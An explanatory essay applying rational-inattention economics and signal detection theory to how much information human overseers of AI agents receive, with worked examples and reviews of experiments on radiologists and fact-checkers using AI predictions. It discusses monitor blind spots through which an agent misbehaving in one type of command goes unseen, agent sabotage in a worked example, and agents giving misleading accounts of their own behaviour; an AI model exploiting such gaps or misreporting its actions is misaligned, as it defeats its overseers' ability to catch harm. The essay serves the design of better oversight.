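# How much information human overseers of AI systems should receive

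## Why an overseer's attention is limited, and how economists model it

An overseer is a person whose job is to notice when an AI system does something wrong or harmful, and to stop it. Some overseers watch a tool that produces one result at a time, such as a program that marks suspected bleeding on a brain scan. Others supervise an agent, an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands or editing files on a computer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes agents that produce plans, commands and written reasoning faster than people can meaningfully review them. Somebody therefore has to decide how much of this material reaches the overseer, and economists have a fairly exact theory of what people do with information when examining it takes effort.

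Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, and that the design of those systems helps overseers stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the output. As of December 2026, the article does not yet apply. An amending regulation sets its start at 2 December 2027 for systems in listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

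### What an overseer does and what an overseer can see

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight into monitoring and intervening. Monitoring means observing a system's behaviour against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a professional norm. Intervening means acting on what monitoring finds, for example by correcting an output, halting a process, escalating a case or retraining the system. To intervene, an overseer needs enough understanding to see that action is necessary and enough control to carry it out. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm rarer or milder. By that standard, information is worth giving an overseer only if it can change what someone does.

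The right amount of information also depends on the overseer's role. A radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient needs that patient's scan immediately. A designer who monitors the same tool for declining accuracy, and eventually retrains it, would be overwhelmed by individual scans and wants totals over weeks or months. Gaube and colleagues call these real-time and systemic oversight, and add another layer for compliance officers, who enforce rules and contracts.

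A disclosure policy is a rule for what to show the overseer and when. The policy that discloses the most provides the full log, an automatic record of every action the agent took. The log is hard to slant because the agent does not write it, but it is long. A second policy relies on a monitor, which is software, often another AI model, that checks the agent's behaviour and raises an alert when something looks wrong. A third provides a summary, written by either the agent or another model. Summaries are quick to read, but the overseer cannot see what the writer left out. A fourth uses random audits, which check items picked by chance. An audit of a few hundred actions gives a fair estimate of how often things go wrong, but it will miss most of the individual cases.

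A filter is any rule or model that decides which items reach the overseer, and its blind spot is a class of behaviour that it never passes on. Handing over the full log still leaves a filter in place, because a person who skims 100,000 lines also selects among them, and nobody knows by what rule.

### Base rates and false alarms

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are bad. The base rate, the share of actions that are bad, is 1 in 1,000. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take about 278 hours, or seven working weeks. So the overseer uses a monitor that catches 90% of the bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones.

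The monitor raises 90 correct alerts and 999 false ones (1% of the 99,900 good actions). Only 90 of the 1,089 alerts the overseer receives point to anything bad, so the alerts' precision is about 8%.

Before any alert, the odds that a given action is bad are 1 to 999. The monitor flags 90% of bad actions and 1% of good ones, so an alert multiplies those odds by 90. They become 90 to 999, which means about one alert in twelve is real. Many people expect the share to be nearer 90%, because they confuse the chance that a bad action triggers an alert with the chance that an alert means a bad action. For half of the alerts to be real at this base rate, the monitor would have to flag fewer than one good action in a thousand while still catching 90% of bad ones.

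The monitor's owner can make it stricter or more lenient by changing how much suspicion it takes to raise an alert. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar and hearing in the 1950s, separates this threshold from how well a detector tells good from bad. If the monitor gives every action a suspicion score, and the scores of good and bad actions follow two bell curves of equal width, the 90% and 1% figures imply that the curves' centers are about 3.6 standard deviations apart. The table shows the results for the same 100,000 actions when the owner moves the threshold and the monitor's underlying ability stays the same.

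| Good actions flagged | Bad actions caught, of 100 | Alerts | Precision | Reading time at 10 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 70 | 170 | 41% | 28 minutes |
| 1% | 90 | 1,089 | 8.3% | 3 hours |
| 5% | 98 | 5,093 | 1.9% | 14 hours |
| 10% | 99 | 10,089 | 1.0% | 28 hours |

Moving from the second row to the first gives the overseer more than 900 fewer alerts but lets 20 more bad actions through. Only a better monitor, which would separate the two curves further, can reduce both numbers. The right threshold depends on the base rate and on how serious each kind of mistake is. It also depends on whether the overseer will read the alerts, which the table doesn't show.

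### Attention as a cost

Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist, argued in 1971 that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so abundant information makes attention scarce. In the standard theory of a single decision maker, extra information can't hurt if it takes no effort to process, since the person can always ignore it, though in some models it does harm even then. When processing information does take attention, it may be sensible to ignore most of the material, and the person has to decide which part to ignore.

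Christopher Sims modelled limited attention mathematically in his theory of rational inattention, which he set out most fully in a 2003 paper. In the theory, people choose how much to learn by weighing the value of information against the attention it takes. Sims measured the uncertainty in a belief by its entropy, a measure he borrowed from communications engineering. Entropy is the sum of each possibility's probability multiplied by the logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A fair coin toss carries 0.69 nats of uncertainty, while an action with a 1% chance of being bad carries only 0.056 nats, because the overseer is already nearly sure.

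The average drop in entropy from learning something is the mutual information between what the person observes and the truth. The theory assumes that the effort of learning is proportional to this quantity, and so to the expected number of yes-or-no questions the person would have to ask to learn that much.

In Sims's model, people can take in only a fixed amount of information, and they choose what that information is about. In Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, people can take in as much information as they like, but each unit of uncertainty they remove reduces their payoff by a constant amount, λ (lambda), called the attention cost. The difference matters for oversight because, with a fixed capacity, higher stakes only shift attention from one thing to another, whereas with an attention cost, people look harder when more is at stake.

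A decision in Matějka and McKay's model runs as follows. The person starts with a prior belief about how good each option is. They choose what to find out, with complete freedom over which questions to ask and how precise the answers should be. Then they pick the option that looks best in the light of the answers. Matějka and McKay prove that a person who does all this optimally ends up choosing with these probabilities:

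probability of choosing option i = Pᵢ·e^(vᵢ/λ) ÷ (sum of Pⱼ·e^(vⱼ/λ) over all options j)

In the formula, vᵢ is the true payoff of option i, unknown to the person in advance, and Pᵢ is how often they choose that option on average over all the situations they might face. The P terms reflect the person's prior beliefs and habits, while the exponential terms depend on the true payoffs. When λ is close to zero, the person nearly always chooses the best option. When λ is very large, the exponentials all approach 1, so the true payoffs stop affecting the choice and the person picks whatever looked best beforehand. If the options look identical in advance, all the P terms are equal and the formula becomes the logit rule, a standard way for economists to describe choices among products or bus routes.

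In this model, rationally inattentive overseers make errors because they choose not to look closely. They let some bad actions through even when the evidence is in the log, since finding it would take more attention than it is worth.

They also show that under the best strategy, a person chooses each option in exactly one state of belief. If two different findings lead to the same choice, the person spends attention on a distinction and then doesn't use it. An overseer who can only approve or block therefore has no use for seven grades of suspicion, but one who can also pause the agent, ask it a question or call a colleague can use more detail.

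### An overseer who approves or blocks

Suppose an overseer must approve or block each action an agent proposes, and a share p of the actions is bad. Approving a bad action causes a loss of L = 50, and blocking a good one causes a loss of c = 1, for example from the delay. Correct decisions cause no loss. Attention adds a loss of λ = 50 per nat of information. This is a high rate, since learning with certainty how a fair coin landed would add about as much loss as 35 needless blocks.

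When is it worth reading anything at all? Matějka and McKay show that the best average shares of approving and blocking, call them A and B, are the ones that maximise the average of

λ·log(A·e^(payoff of approving/λ) + B·e^(payoff of blocking/λ))

over good and bad actions. Start from an overseer who approves everything unread, so A = 1 and B = 0, and shift a sliver of probability towards blocking. If the action is good, the quantity inside the logarithm falls from 1 towards e^(−c/λ), a proportional loss of 1 − e^(−c/λ) for each unit shifted. If it is bad, the quantity rises from e^(−L/λ) towards 1, a proportional gain of e^(L/λ) − 1. Good actions turn up with frequency 1 − p and bad ones with frequency p. Weigh the gain against the loss in those proportions, rearrange, and the shift pays only if

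(1 − p)·e^(−c/λ) + p·e^(L/λ) > 1

With the numbers above, e^(−c/λ) is 0.980 and e^(L/λ) is 2.718. At p = 0.01 the sum is 0.998, so the overseer approves without reading. At p = 0.015 it is 1.006, and some reading is worthwhile. The overseer starts reading when the share of bad items passes about 1.1%.

At 1%, approving actions unread minimizes the overseer's expected loss, though it can look like negligence. Each unread approval has a 1% chance of losing 50, an average loss of 0.50. Reading closely enough to be certain would remove 0.056 nats of uncertainty, and at 50 per nat the attention required is equivalent to a loss of 2.80. Less precise reading would take less attention, but the test shows that no form of it is worthwhile either.

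When 1.5% of actions are bad, "some reading" means very little. Under the formula, the overseer blocks 38% of the bad actions and 18% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 actions, 15 of them bad, the overseer blocks about 6 bad ones and nearly 180 good ones. The overseer removes only 2% of their uncertainty, roughly what a glance achieves, and blocks whatever looks slightly off. The average cost per action, including attention, falls only slightly, from 0.75 to 0.72.

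Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice*, show that rationally inattentive people seriously consider only a subset of their options, called the consideration set. For an overseer below the threshold, at p = 0.01, that set does not include "block". The button is still on the screen, but the overseer will not press it whatever the log contains.

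### What a filter does to reading

The sum in the test is 0.982 at the monitor example's base rate of 1 in 1,000. An overseer with the costs above, given the raw stream of 100,000 actions, approves all of them, so the complete log has no effect on the decisions. All 100 bad actions go through, at a total cost of 5,000.

If the monitor filters actions before the overseer sees them, using the threshold in the third row of the table, it flags 5% of good actions. The overseer receives 5,093 alerts, of which 1.9% are real. The sum rises to 1.013, so reading becomes worthwhile, and an overseer who follows the formula blocks about 62 of the 100 bad actions. The monitor adds no information about a flagged action except that it is suspicious, but it raises the share of bad actions among those the overseer receives, and that share determines whether reading is worthwhile.

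The overseer no longer sees whatever the filter removed, in this case two or three bad actions. These are now among some 95,000 unflagged actions that the overseer has even less reason to open than before. With the original threshold, the monitor misses 10 bad actions among the 98,911 it passes as harmless, or about one in 9,900. A random audit of 1,000 of those would have roughly a 10% chance of finding at least one.

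Scattered misses like these are less serious than systematic ones. If the monitor never examines one type of command, every bad action of that type goes through, and an agent that misbehaves only in that way will appear to have done nothing wrong, however carefully the overseer reads the alerts. A random audit can find such a gap because it can sample commands the monitor never examines, but it needs to be large or run for a long time.

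Higher precision can lead an overseer to read less. By the same reasoning as before, an overseer who would otherwise block everything unread gains from reading only if (1 − p)·e^(c/λ) + p·e^(−L/λ) exceeds 1. With the values used here, this condition fails once the bad share passes about 3.1%. The overseer therefore reads only when between 1.1% and 3.1% of the items are bad, approving unread below that range and blocking unread above it. The monitor's original alerts, 8% of which are bad, fall above the range, so the overseer blocks them unread. Attention is worth most near 2%, where approving everything unread and blocking everything unread have the same expected loss.

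Blocking every alert unread also does fairly well with these numbers. If the overseer or a script blocks all 1,089 of the original alerts without opening any, the total cost is about 1,500, made up of 999 for needless blocks and 500 for the ten misses. When the overseer instead reads the 5,093 alerts, the total is about 4,400, including the cost of attention. When attention costs this much and a needless block costs this little, having a person review alerts adds cost and brings little benefit. The answer changes if blocking good work is costly or if reading costs less.

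A designer can also lower λ by making reading easier, with a clear display or a short, accurate explanation beside each alert. Lowering λ from 50 to 10 widens the range in which reading is worthwhile to between 0.06% and 9.6%, which includes both the raw stream and the 8% alerts. A filter and a better display change different terms of the same formula, but the display leaves nothing out. The full log would still take seven working weeks to read unless the display also cut the time per item.

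### Where real overseers depart from the model

The model describes an idealised person, and experiments have tested how closely real people resemble it. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) used data from three earlier experiments to test whether people pay more attention when more is at stake, as Matějka and McKay assume, or work at a fixed capacity, as Sims assumed. In one of the experiments, people looked at 100 red and blue balls on a screen and guessed whether 49 or 51 were red. A correct guess earned between 5 and 95 points, and each point gave them a one-in-a-hundred chance of a cash prize. People did pay more attention when the reward was higher, but raising it nineteenfold increased accuracy only from 67% to 75%.

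Rewards also improved performance when people counted balls or identified which shape appeared most often, but there was no strong evidence that rewards helped people judge the size of an angle. Caplin and colleagues suggest that fixed capacity may fit tasks where extra effort does not reveal much more. Some oversight is surely like that, since neither a bonus nor a warning will help an overseer who lacks the knowledge to recognise a dangerous command. In *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2017) list weak response to incentives as one of the known ways people depart from the entropy model.

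Complete freedom to choose one's questions is another idealisation. A real overseer works from a screen that somebody else designed, and may have no easy way to ask the one question that would settle the matter. The facts in the model also stay fixed while the person inspects them, but agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, as Mitchell and colleagues note. Such accounts make the truth harder to find in the cases where it matters.

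The p in the test is the overseer's estimate of the bad share, and overseers aren't told the true figure. Someone who has watched an agent behave well for a month may put the bad share at 0.5% when it is really 1.5%, and will stop reading while it is still worthwhile. An overseer makes the opposite mistake by assuming that a monitor's 90% catch rate means 90% of its alerts are real. That overseer will block nearly everything it flags at first, and may stop trusting the monitor altogether after the first dozen false alarms.

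The model holds the attention cost λ constant, but people tire. Suppose λ doubles from 50 to 100 over a long shift. The sum at p = 0.015 then falls from 1.006 to just under 1, and an overseer who read requests in the morning approves them without reading in the afternoon, even though the agent, the stakes and the alerts haven't changed. Mitchell and colleagues describe something similar, which they call approval fatigue, among people who use agents and must repeatedly click through permission requests. They also argue that people who rely on automation for long periods lose the skills they would need to catch its mistakes. In the model, this means λ rises over years, partly because of the work itself. A designer who measures overseers' performance in their first week will therefore overestimate how well they perform a year later.

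Perhaps the most serious gap is that L measures only the overseer's loss. An overseer who approves a bad action often bears only part of the harm, while the delay from blocking a good one falls on them. If the overseer bears 10 of the 50 and everything else stays the same, reading is worthwhile only when more than 8.2% of the items are bad. The overseer will then skip the alerts at 1.9% precision, which were worth reading when the whole loss was their own, and the organisation will still lose 50 each time one of them is real.

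## When extra information makes a decision worse

The argument that free information can't hurt, because its recipient can always ignore it, is about the recipient's own welfare, including the effort they spend. Someone who receives advice can usually look further before acting. A doctor who sees a risk score can still order a test, and an overseer who sees a monitor's verdict can still open the log. If the advice makes looking further seem unnecessary or too much trouble, the person may save a lot of effort but make a slightly worse decision. This leaves them better off overall but harms the people who depend on the decision.

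*Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) distinguishes gross utility from net utility. Gross utility, or decision quality, is the expected payoff of the final action. Net utility is gross utility minus the cost of checking. The person doing the checking maximises net utility, while a patient or an employer may care only about gross utility.

### A sender who leaves things out

In *Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) study a well-meaning sender who decides what information to make available to a reader. The reader can skip any part of it or take it in less precisely, but can't learn more than the sender provides. The reader weighs better decisions against the effort of paying attention, while the sender cares only about the quality of the decision. If the world has only two possible states, full disclosure is the sender's best policy whatever the payoffs and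 attention costs. With three or more states, full disclosure is best in some problems, but in others withholding some information leads to better decisions.

With two possible states, all information helps the reader tell one from the other, so anything the reader attends to is relevant to the decision. With three, the reader also chooses which differences to learn about, and may choose ones that are easy to learn but help little with the decision. The sender can then do better by withholding the easy information.

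In *Optimal Attention Management* (2020), the same economists model a teacher preparing a student for an exam in which the right answer to each question is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student may answer with any number from −1 to 1 and loses the square of the distance from the right answer. The student also loses κ (kappa) times the squared distance between their beliefs before and after learning, which represents the effort of attention.

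Suppose the three answers are equally likely and κ is 0.8. A student who sees everything learns to tell true from false, but not to recognise the uncertain questions. They answer 2/3 or −2/3 to every question and lose 0.22 points on average. The teacher can reduce this loss by presenting about a fifth of the true and false questions as uncertain. The student can then no longer separate true from false perfectly while ignoring the third category, so their best use of attention is to learn all three labels. They answer 1, −1 or 0, are wrong only on the mislabelled questions, and lose 0.14 points on average.

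The best policy depends on κ, which measures how much effort attention takes. If the answers are equally likely, the teacher should disclose everything when κ is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and about 0.86, the teacher should present some true and false questions as uncertain. Above that, the teacher should present uncertain questions as true or false, until the student stops attending to anything at κ = 2.

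I would not want anyone to build a monitor this way.

The student is only just willing to learn all three labels, so if the teacher guesses κ slightly too low, the student goes back to telling only true from false, now with degraded material. The average loss then jumps to 0.39, well above the loss under full disclosure. The case for withholding is stronger when the sender only has to leave out a distraction. Lipnowski and colleagues point to a model of court trials by Lester, Persico and Visschers, in which a judge who excludes some evidence can reduce sentencing errors because jurors examine the rest more closely.

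### Advice on a yes-or-no question

*Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) models a person who receives a machine's prediction and then decides how hard to think. The machine's information is accurate but sometimes incomplete, and absorbing it takes no effort. The person faces two possible states and two actions, and their own attention takes effort, modelled as in the basic rational inattention model. In this setting, machine input always improves overall accuracy, but it can make one type of error, such as false positives, more common. It can also make people work harder when they are most constrained, for instance by time pressure or multitasking.

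The overseer from the earlier example shows how this can happen. Without a monitor, the overseer approves everything unread and so never blocks a good action. The monitor's 5,093 alerts make reading worthwhile, and the overseer then wrongly blocks nearly 2,000 good actions. The overseer also spends more effort, but the loss from wrong decisions falls from 5,000 to about 3,800. Anyone who judged the monitor by complaints about blocked work would conclude that it had made things worse.

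Chen and colleagues extend the accuracy result to every problem with two states, whatever the actions and payoffs. Their argument uses a function G, where G(μ) is the decision quality a person achieves when they start from belief μ and then check as much as suits them. Advice splits the starting belief μ₀ into several possible beliefs μ_y, which arise with probabilities α_y and average out to μ₀. Therefore

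change in decision quality = (sum of α_y·G(μ_y) over all messages y) − G(μ₀)

This change is never negative if G is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Otherwise, for some starting belief, some advice with only two possible messages will lower decision quality.

With two states, a belief is a single number, and G is always convex. Without checking, decision quality is the highest of several straight lines, one for each action, which makes it convex. Checking changes decision quality only in the ranges of belief where people find checking worthwhile. In the earlier example, an overseer whose estimate of the bad share is between 1.1% and 3.1% reads until the estimate reaches one of those ends, then approves at 1.1% or blocks at 3.1%. Decision quality within the range therefore follows a straight line between its values at the two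 ends, and replacing part of a convex curve with such a line leaves the curve convex.

So when an action is simply good or bad, no setting of the monitor's threshold can make this overseer's decisions worse than they would be without a monitor. The monitor may change how much the overseer reads, but the overseer is reading only to find out whether the action is good or bad.

### How accurate advice can stop useful checking

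The result can fail with only three states. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who is low-risk with probability 0.3, contraindicated (treatment would do harm) with probability 0.6, or severely ill with probability 0.1. Treating has a value of 1, −3 and 3 respectively, and not treating has a value of 0. Each nat of attention subtracts 1 from the value.

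Treating everyone would yield −1.2 on average, so a doctor who couldn't check would treat nobody. Checking is worthwhile, however, because the sum in the same kind of test as for the overseer is 2.85, well above 1. The severely ill account for 2.01 of that sum, although they are only a tenth of the patients. The doctor checks, treats about 23% of patients, and achieves a gross utility of 0.364. Subtracting 0.244 for the checking leaves a net utility of 0.120.

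Now the doctor learns from an AI system, without error, whether each patient is severely ill, and treats those who are. Each remaining patient has a one-third chance of being low-risk and a two-thirds chance of being contraindicated. The test gives 0.94, so checking is no longer worthwhile, and the doctor treats none of them. Gross utility falls by 17.6%, to 0.1 × 3 = 0.300. Net utility is the same, because the doctor no longer checks anyone.

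| True condition | Share of patients | Payoff of treating | Treated without advice | Treated with advice | Change in average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 30% | 1 | 44% | 0% | −0.133 |
| Contraindicated | 60% | −3 | 1.4% | 0% | +0.026 |
| Severely ill | 10% | 3 | 86% | 100% | +0.043 |

The loss comes entirely from low-risk patients, about whom the AI system gave no false information. Without advice, the doctor found many of them while looking for severe cases. The advice removed the main reason for looking, and the remaining reasons didn't justify the effort. If the doctor had kept treating the other patients as before, gross utility would have risen to 0.407.

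Chen and colleagues call this concentrated shutdown. Checking was valuable before the advice, but it stops whichever message the advice produces. The effect persists under small changes in the probabilities, payoffs and attention cost.

### Attention that moves to the wrong distinction

Advice can also lower decision quality even when the person keeps checking. Chen and colleagues describe a reviewer who sorts cases into three urgent categories and one routine category. A correct answer is worth 30 if the case is urgent and 5 if it is routine. A case has a 12.7% chance of falling in each urgent category and a 62% chance of being routine. Each nat of attention the reviewer uses subtracts 100 from their payoff. Without advice, the reviewer never answers "routine", even though most cases are routine, and uses all their attention to tell the urgent categories apart.

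Four times in five, the advice raises the probability of the routine category to 70%, and the reviewer then chooses "routine" about 85% of the time and gives much less attention to the urgent distinctions. Otherwise the advice lowers that probability to 30%, and the reviewer sorts among the urgent categories as before. Total attention use falls by almost half and net utility rises, but gross utility drops from 4.594 to 4.567. Chen and colleagues call this attention dilution.

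The loss is only 0.6%, and it occurs only under fairly narrow conditions. When the task is to name the right category and attention has an entropy cost, advice can't make decisions worse if all categories are equally important or if there are only three categories. This result doesn't apply to the doctor's problem, because the doctor has to choose between two actions for three conditions instead of naming the condition.

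### Better advice can hurt before it helps

The doctor's example also shows that decisions can get worse and then better as advice becomes steadily more informative. Suppose the AI system announces whether the patient is severely ill in some cases and stays silent in the rest. As the share of cases with an announcement rises from zero to one, gross utility falls in a straight line from 0.364 to 0.300. If the system then starts to reveal the exact condition in a growing share of cases, gross utility rises towards 0.600, the payoff of treating every severe and low-risk patient and nobody else. It returns to 0.364 when the system reveals the exact condition in about 21% of cases.

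Chen and colleagues prove that such a path exists whenever some advice is harmful, but they don't show that decisions get worse at some point on every path to better advice. So a developer who improves a tool a little and sees worse decisions can't infer from that alone that the improvement was a mistake, or that more of the same will help.

Making advice easier to understand can have a similar effect. In another of their numerical examples, interpreting the advice takes attention, and the person does it before deciding what else to check. Gross utility is 3.71 without advice and 3.47 when interpretation is effortless. As interpretation gets harder, gross utility first falls slightly further, to 3.45, because the person takes in less of the advice but still doesn't check for themselves. When interpretation is hard enough, the person ignores the advice and resumes checking, and gross utility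 returns to 3.71. A clearer display of the verdict can therefore discourage an overseer from checking the evidence, whereas a clearer display of the evidence made reading it worthwhile in the earlier example.

### What the results depend on

Whether free information can hurt the person who receives it depends on how the cost of attention is modeled. With the entropy-based cost, also called the Shannon cost, advice never lowers net utility. Chen and colleagues give a version of the treatment problem with a quadratic cost, in which advice lowers gross utility by 22.5% and net utility by 21.1%. The doctor can't avoid this loss by ignoring the advice, because it has already changed what they believe, and the cost of a check depends on the belief they start from. Repeating the original check after the advice can cost more on average than before under the quadratic cost, but not under the Shannon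 cost.

Experiments show that people respond to rewards more weakly than the entropy model predicts, so the predicted net gain is unreliable. The two-state result is more robust because it holds for a broad family of attention costs, including both of these. Shutdown occurs only when using attention has a cost. A doctor with a fixed capacity for attention and no other use for it, as in Sims's model, would use the freed attention to distinguish low-risk patients from contraindicated ones.

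All these models also assume that people know how reliable their advice is. Without that assumption, even the two-state result fails. The overseer in the earlier example loses 50 for each bad approval and 1 for each needless block. If 2% of actions are bad and there is no monitor, the overseer reads, and the average loss from wrong decisions is 0.75 per action. Now suppose there is a monitor that catches only one bad action in ten and never raises a false alarm. If the overseer believes that it catches nearly all of them, they approve everything it passes, and the average loss rises to 0.90.

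People can also misread a selection of true facts. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) compares sophisticated readers, who consider why an algorithm chose to show certain facts, with naive readers, who take the facts at face value. A selection rule that is ideal for sophisticated readers can do arbitrarily badly for naive ones. In a simulation based on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul, choosing up to ten features to suit each home led to better judgements than showing all 43, because the algorithm could leave out true details that were misleading about a particular home. The readers were simulated, so the result shows that withholding information can help even when reading takes no effort, but not how often it would help real people.

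Who bears the effort matters as much as how large it is. If the hospital gave full weight to the doctor's effort, it would welcome the advice, which raises net utility from 0.120 to 0.300. In the model of Lipnowski and colleagues, a sender who gave full weight to the reader's effort would likewise have no reason to withhold anything, because the reader would already be making the choice the sender wanted. An organisation that pays for its overseers' hours has good reason to count those hours, but someone harmed by an action that an overseer approved without reading about it does not.

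*Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (Ui, 2022) studies people who all receive the same free information and can acquire more privately at an entropy cost. When they receive more shared information, they gather less of their own. This leaves them more uncertain overall if and only if each person wants to act more like the others. Overseers on a panel may likewise prefer to agree with their colleagues, in which case giving them all the same summary could leave the panel knowing less. However, when people gather a lot of information privately, more shared information raises welfare by saving them much of the entropy cost.

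### Showing the verdict before the evidence

An interface that puts a monitor's verdict above the log gives the overseer advice first and then a choice about whether to read on, as in these models. The treatment example applies here if we replace treating a patient with blocking an action. Suppose that 10% of an agent's actions are sabotage, 30% are careless mistakes and 60% are good work, and that blocking them is worth 3, 1 and −3 respectively. If a monitor detects sabotage perfectly, the overseer stops reading the logs of all other actions and blocks none of the careless mistakes, compared with 44% of them without the monitor.

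Moving the verdict below the evidence doesn't solve this by itself. An overseer who knows the verdict is coming has no reason to look for sabotage, and looking for careless mistakes alone still isn't worth the effort. So they scroll past the log to the verdict, and gross utility stays at 0.300.

The order matters if overseers have to record a decision that counts before seeing the monitor's verdict, because they then read as they would without a monitor. If the verdict overrides their decision only when the verdict is sabotage, gross utility reaches 0.407. But they also spend the 0.244 of attention that the verdict would have saved, so their net utility is 0.164 instead of 0.300. Overseers will probably resist such a rule, and it makes sense only where the organisation values catching the extra mistakes more than saving the time.

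Another remedy is for the monitor's verdict to cover more of what matters. If the monitor also identified careless mistakes reliably, the overseer could stop reading without any loss. Showing the verdict first does no harm when an action can only be good or bad and the overseer knows how accurate the monitor is.

Chen and colleagues recommend that organisations record how much people verify, search and review after receiving advice, as well as what they finally decide. A report on sabotage alone would show the share blocked rising from 86% to 100%, and the monitor would look like a complete success. The number of logs opened would show that people had stopped reading them. A random audit would show the careless mistakes they were missing. These make up a third of the actions the monitor clears, so a careful check of ten cleared actions would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one.

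## Experts who are shown an AI's prediction

The models above mostly assume that people know how reliable the advice they receive is and weigh it correctly. Experiments can test this assumption by randomly varying what people see before they decide. The participants in these experiments were radiologists, loan specialists and online volunteers, and the experimenters had an answer to score their decisions against.

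### Radiologists with and without AI predictions

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) is the latest version of an early and much-discussed study that first appeared in July 2023. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. Along with the X-ray, they were randomly assigned to see an AI's probability for each medical condition, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results, none of which the AI had used. In one version of the experiment, each radiologist read the same patients' X-rays with all four combinations of information, with at least two weeks between readings.

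Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the experimenters measured accuracy as agreement with the averaged opinion of five chest specialists. By that measure, the AI alone did better than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not significantly improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history, however, brought their probability estimates about 4% closer to the specialists' average.

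The radiologists did use the AI's predictions, which moved their answers about 18% closer to the AI's. They also spent slightly longer on each case, so reduced effort doesn't explain the result. The predictions helped in some cases and did harm in others, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. They helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and when the radiologist was unsure. They did harm when the AI was unsure, and when the radiologist was already confident that the condition was absent.

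To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists combine the two sources:

log odds reported = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds from the radiologist's own reading)

If someone combines them correctly, b and d both equal 1. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so a prediction that should have quadrupled an expert's estimated odds of disease raised them by only about 43%.

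The harm came from radiologists treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. They also gave the AI too little weight. That wastes information, but it can't explain the harm, because the radiologist's belief still moves in the right direction, just not far enough.

Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients and the AI puts one patient's chance at 30%. A radiologist who saw a shadow on the X-ray and estimated 60% should probably lower that estimate, because the AI assessed the same shadow and gave a lower probability. A radiologist who treats the 30% as separate evidence raises the estimate instead, because 30% is three times the usual rate. In the experiment, radiologists on average raised their probabilities when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, although the correct adjustment was downwards.

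Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should read each case, given the AI's prediction and the cost of a radiologist's time. Most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see the prediction. For one common finding, airspace opacity, radiologists should take part in about half the cases even when missing the condition is extremely harmful.

### Fact-checkers and a confident AI

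*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) studied the division of work more directly, with an easier task. In the first stage, 1,501 people in the United States each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. They also saw an estimate of the probability that a statement was true from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was among the best in mid-2024 and had no web access in this experiment. The experimenters adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, 70% of the statements rated 70% likely to be true were true.

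The analysis centers on V(x), the share of statements that people judge correctly when they see the probability x. Someone who always followed the AI would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger, so human judgement adds something where V(x) is higher than that. At x = 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, against 50% for the AI. When x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have done better to follow the AI. Neither difference is visible in the overall averages, which were 73.5% for people with AI predictions and 73.3% for the AI alone.

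People also worked less when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true. The reduced effort did little damage. The largest loss was on statements the AI rated as probably false, where people's own information became about 3 percentage points less likely to point to the right answer.

Participants' overconfidence reduced their accuracy more than their errors in weighing the AI's prediction. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting people's excessive trust in their own findings would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, out of a possible 2.2, while correcting the weight they gave the AI would add only 0.1. The radiologists had shown the opposite pattern. The economists suggest that professionals may know their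 own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more willing to listen. Neither experiment tests this explanation.

People beat the AI only when it is unsure, so the best policy lets the AI decide any statement it rates below 33% or above 69% and sends the rest to people along with its prediction. The second stage compared this policy with four others, using 2,000 new participants. The times in the table are averages over all statements, where statements the AI decided count as zero.

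| Who decides when the AI is confident | What people see | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Exact probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI | No individual prediction | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People | Exact probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People | One of three levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People | No individual prediction | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

The best policy was more accurate than having people decide everything, and it took less than half as much of their time. Once the AI had decided the statements it was confident about, showing people its predictions on the rest made no measurable difference. Nearly all of the AI's contribution came from deciding the easy statements and selecting which ones people should look at. However, nobody checks the statements the AI decides alone, and the published figures imply that it gets roughly 15% of them wrong.

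The August 2026 version of the study repeats the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model, with web search. Sol alone classifies 86.4% of statements correctly. The best policy still sends 13.9% of them to people, but accuracy rises only to 86.7%. If people decided every statement after seeing Sol's prediction, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These figures assume that people respond to a given probability as they did in 2024. They may also understate Sol's accuracy, since the economists checked 20 of its apparent errors by hand and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

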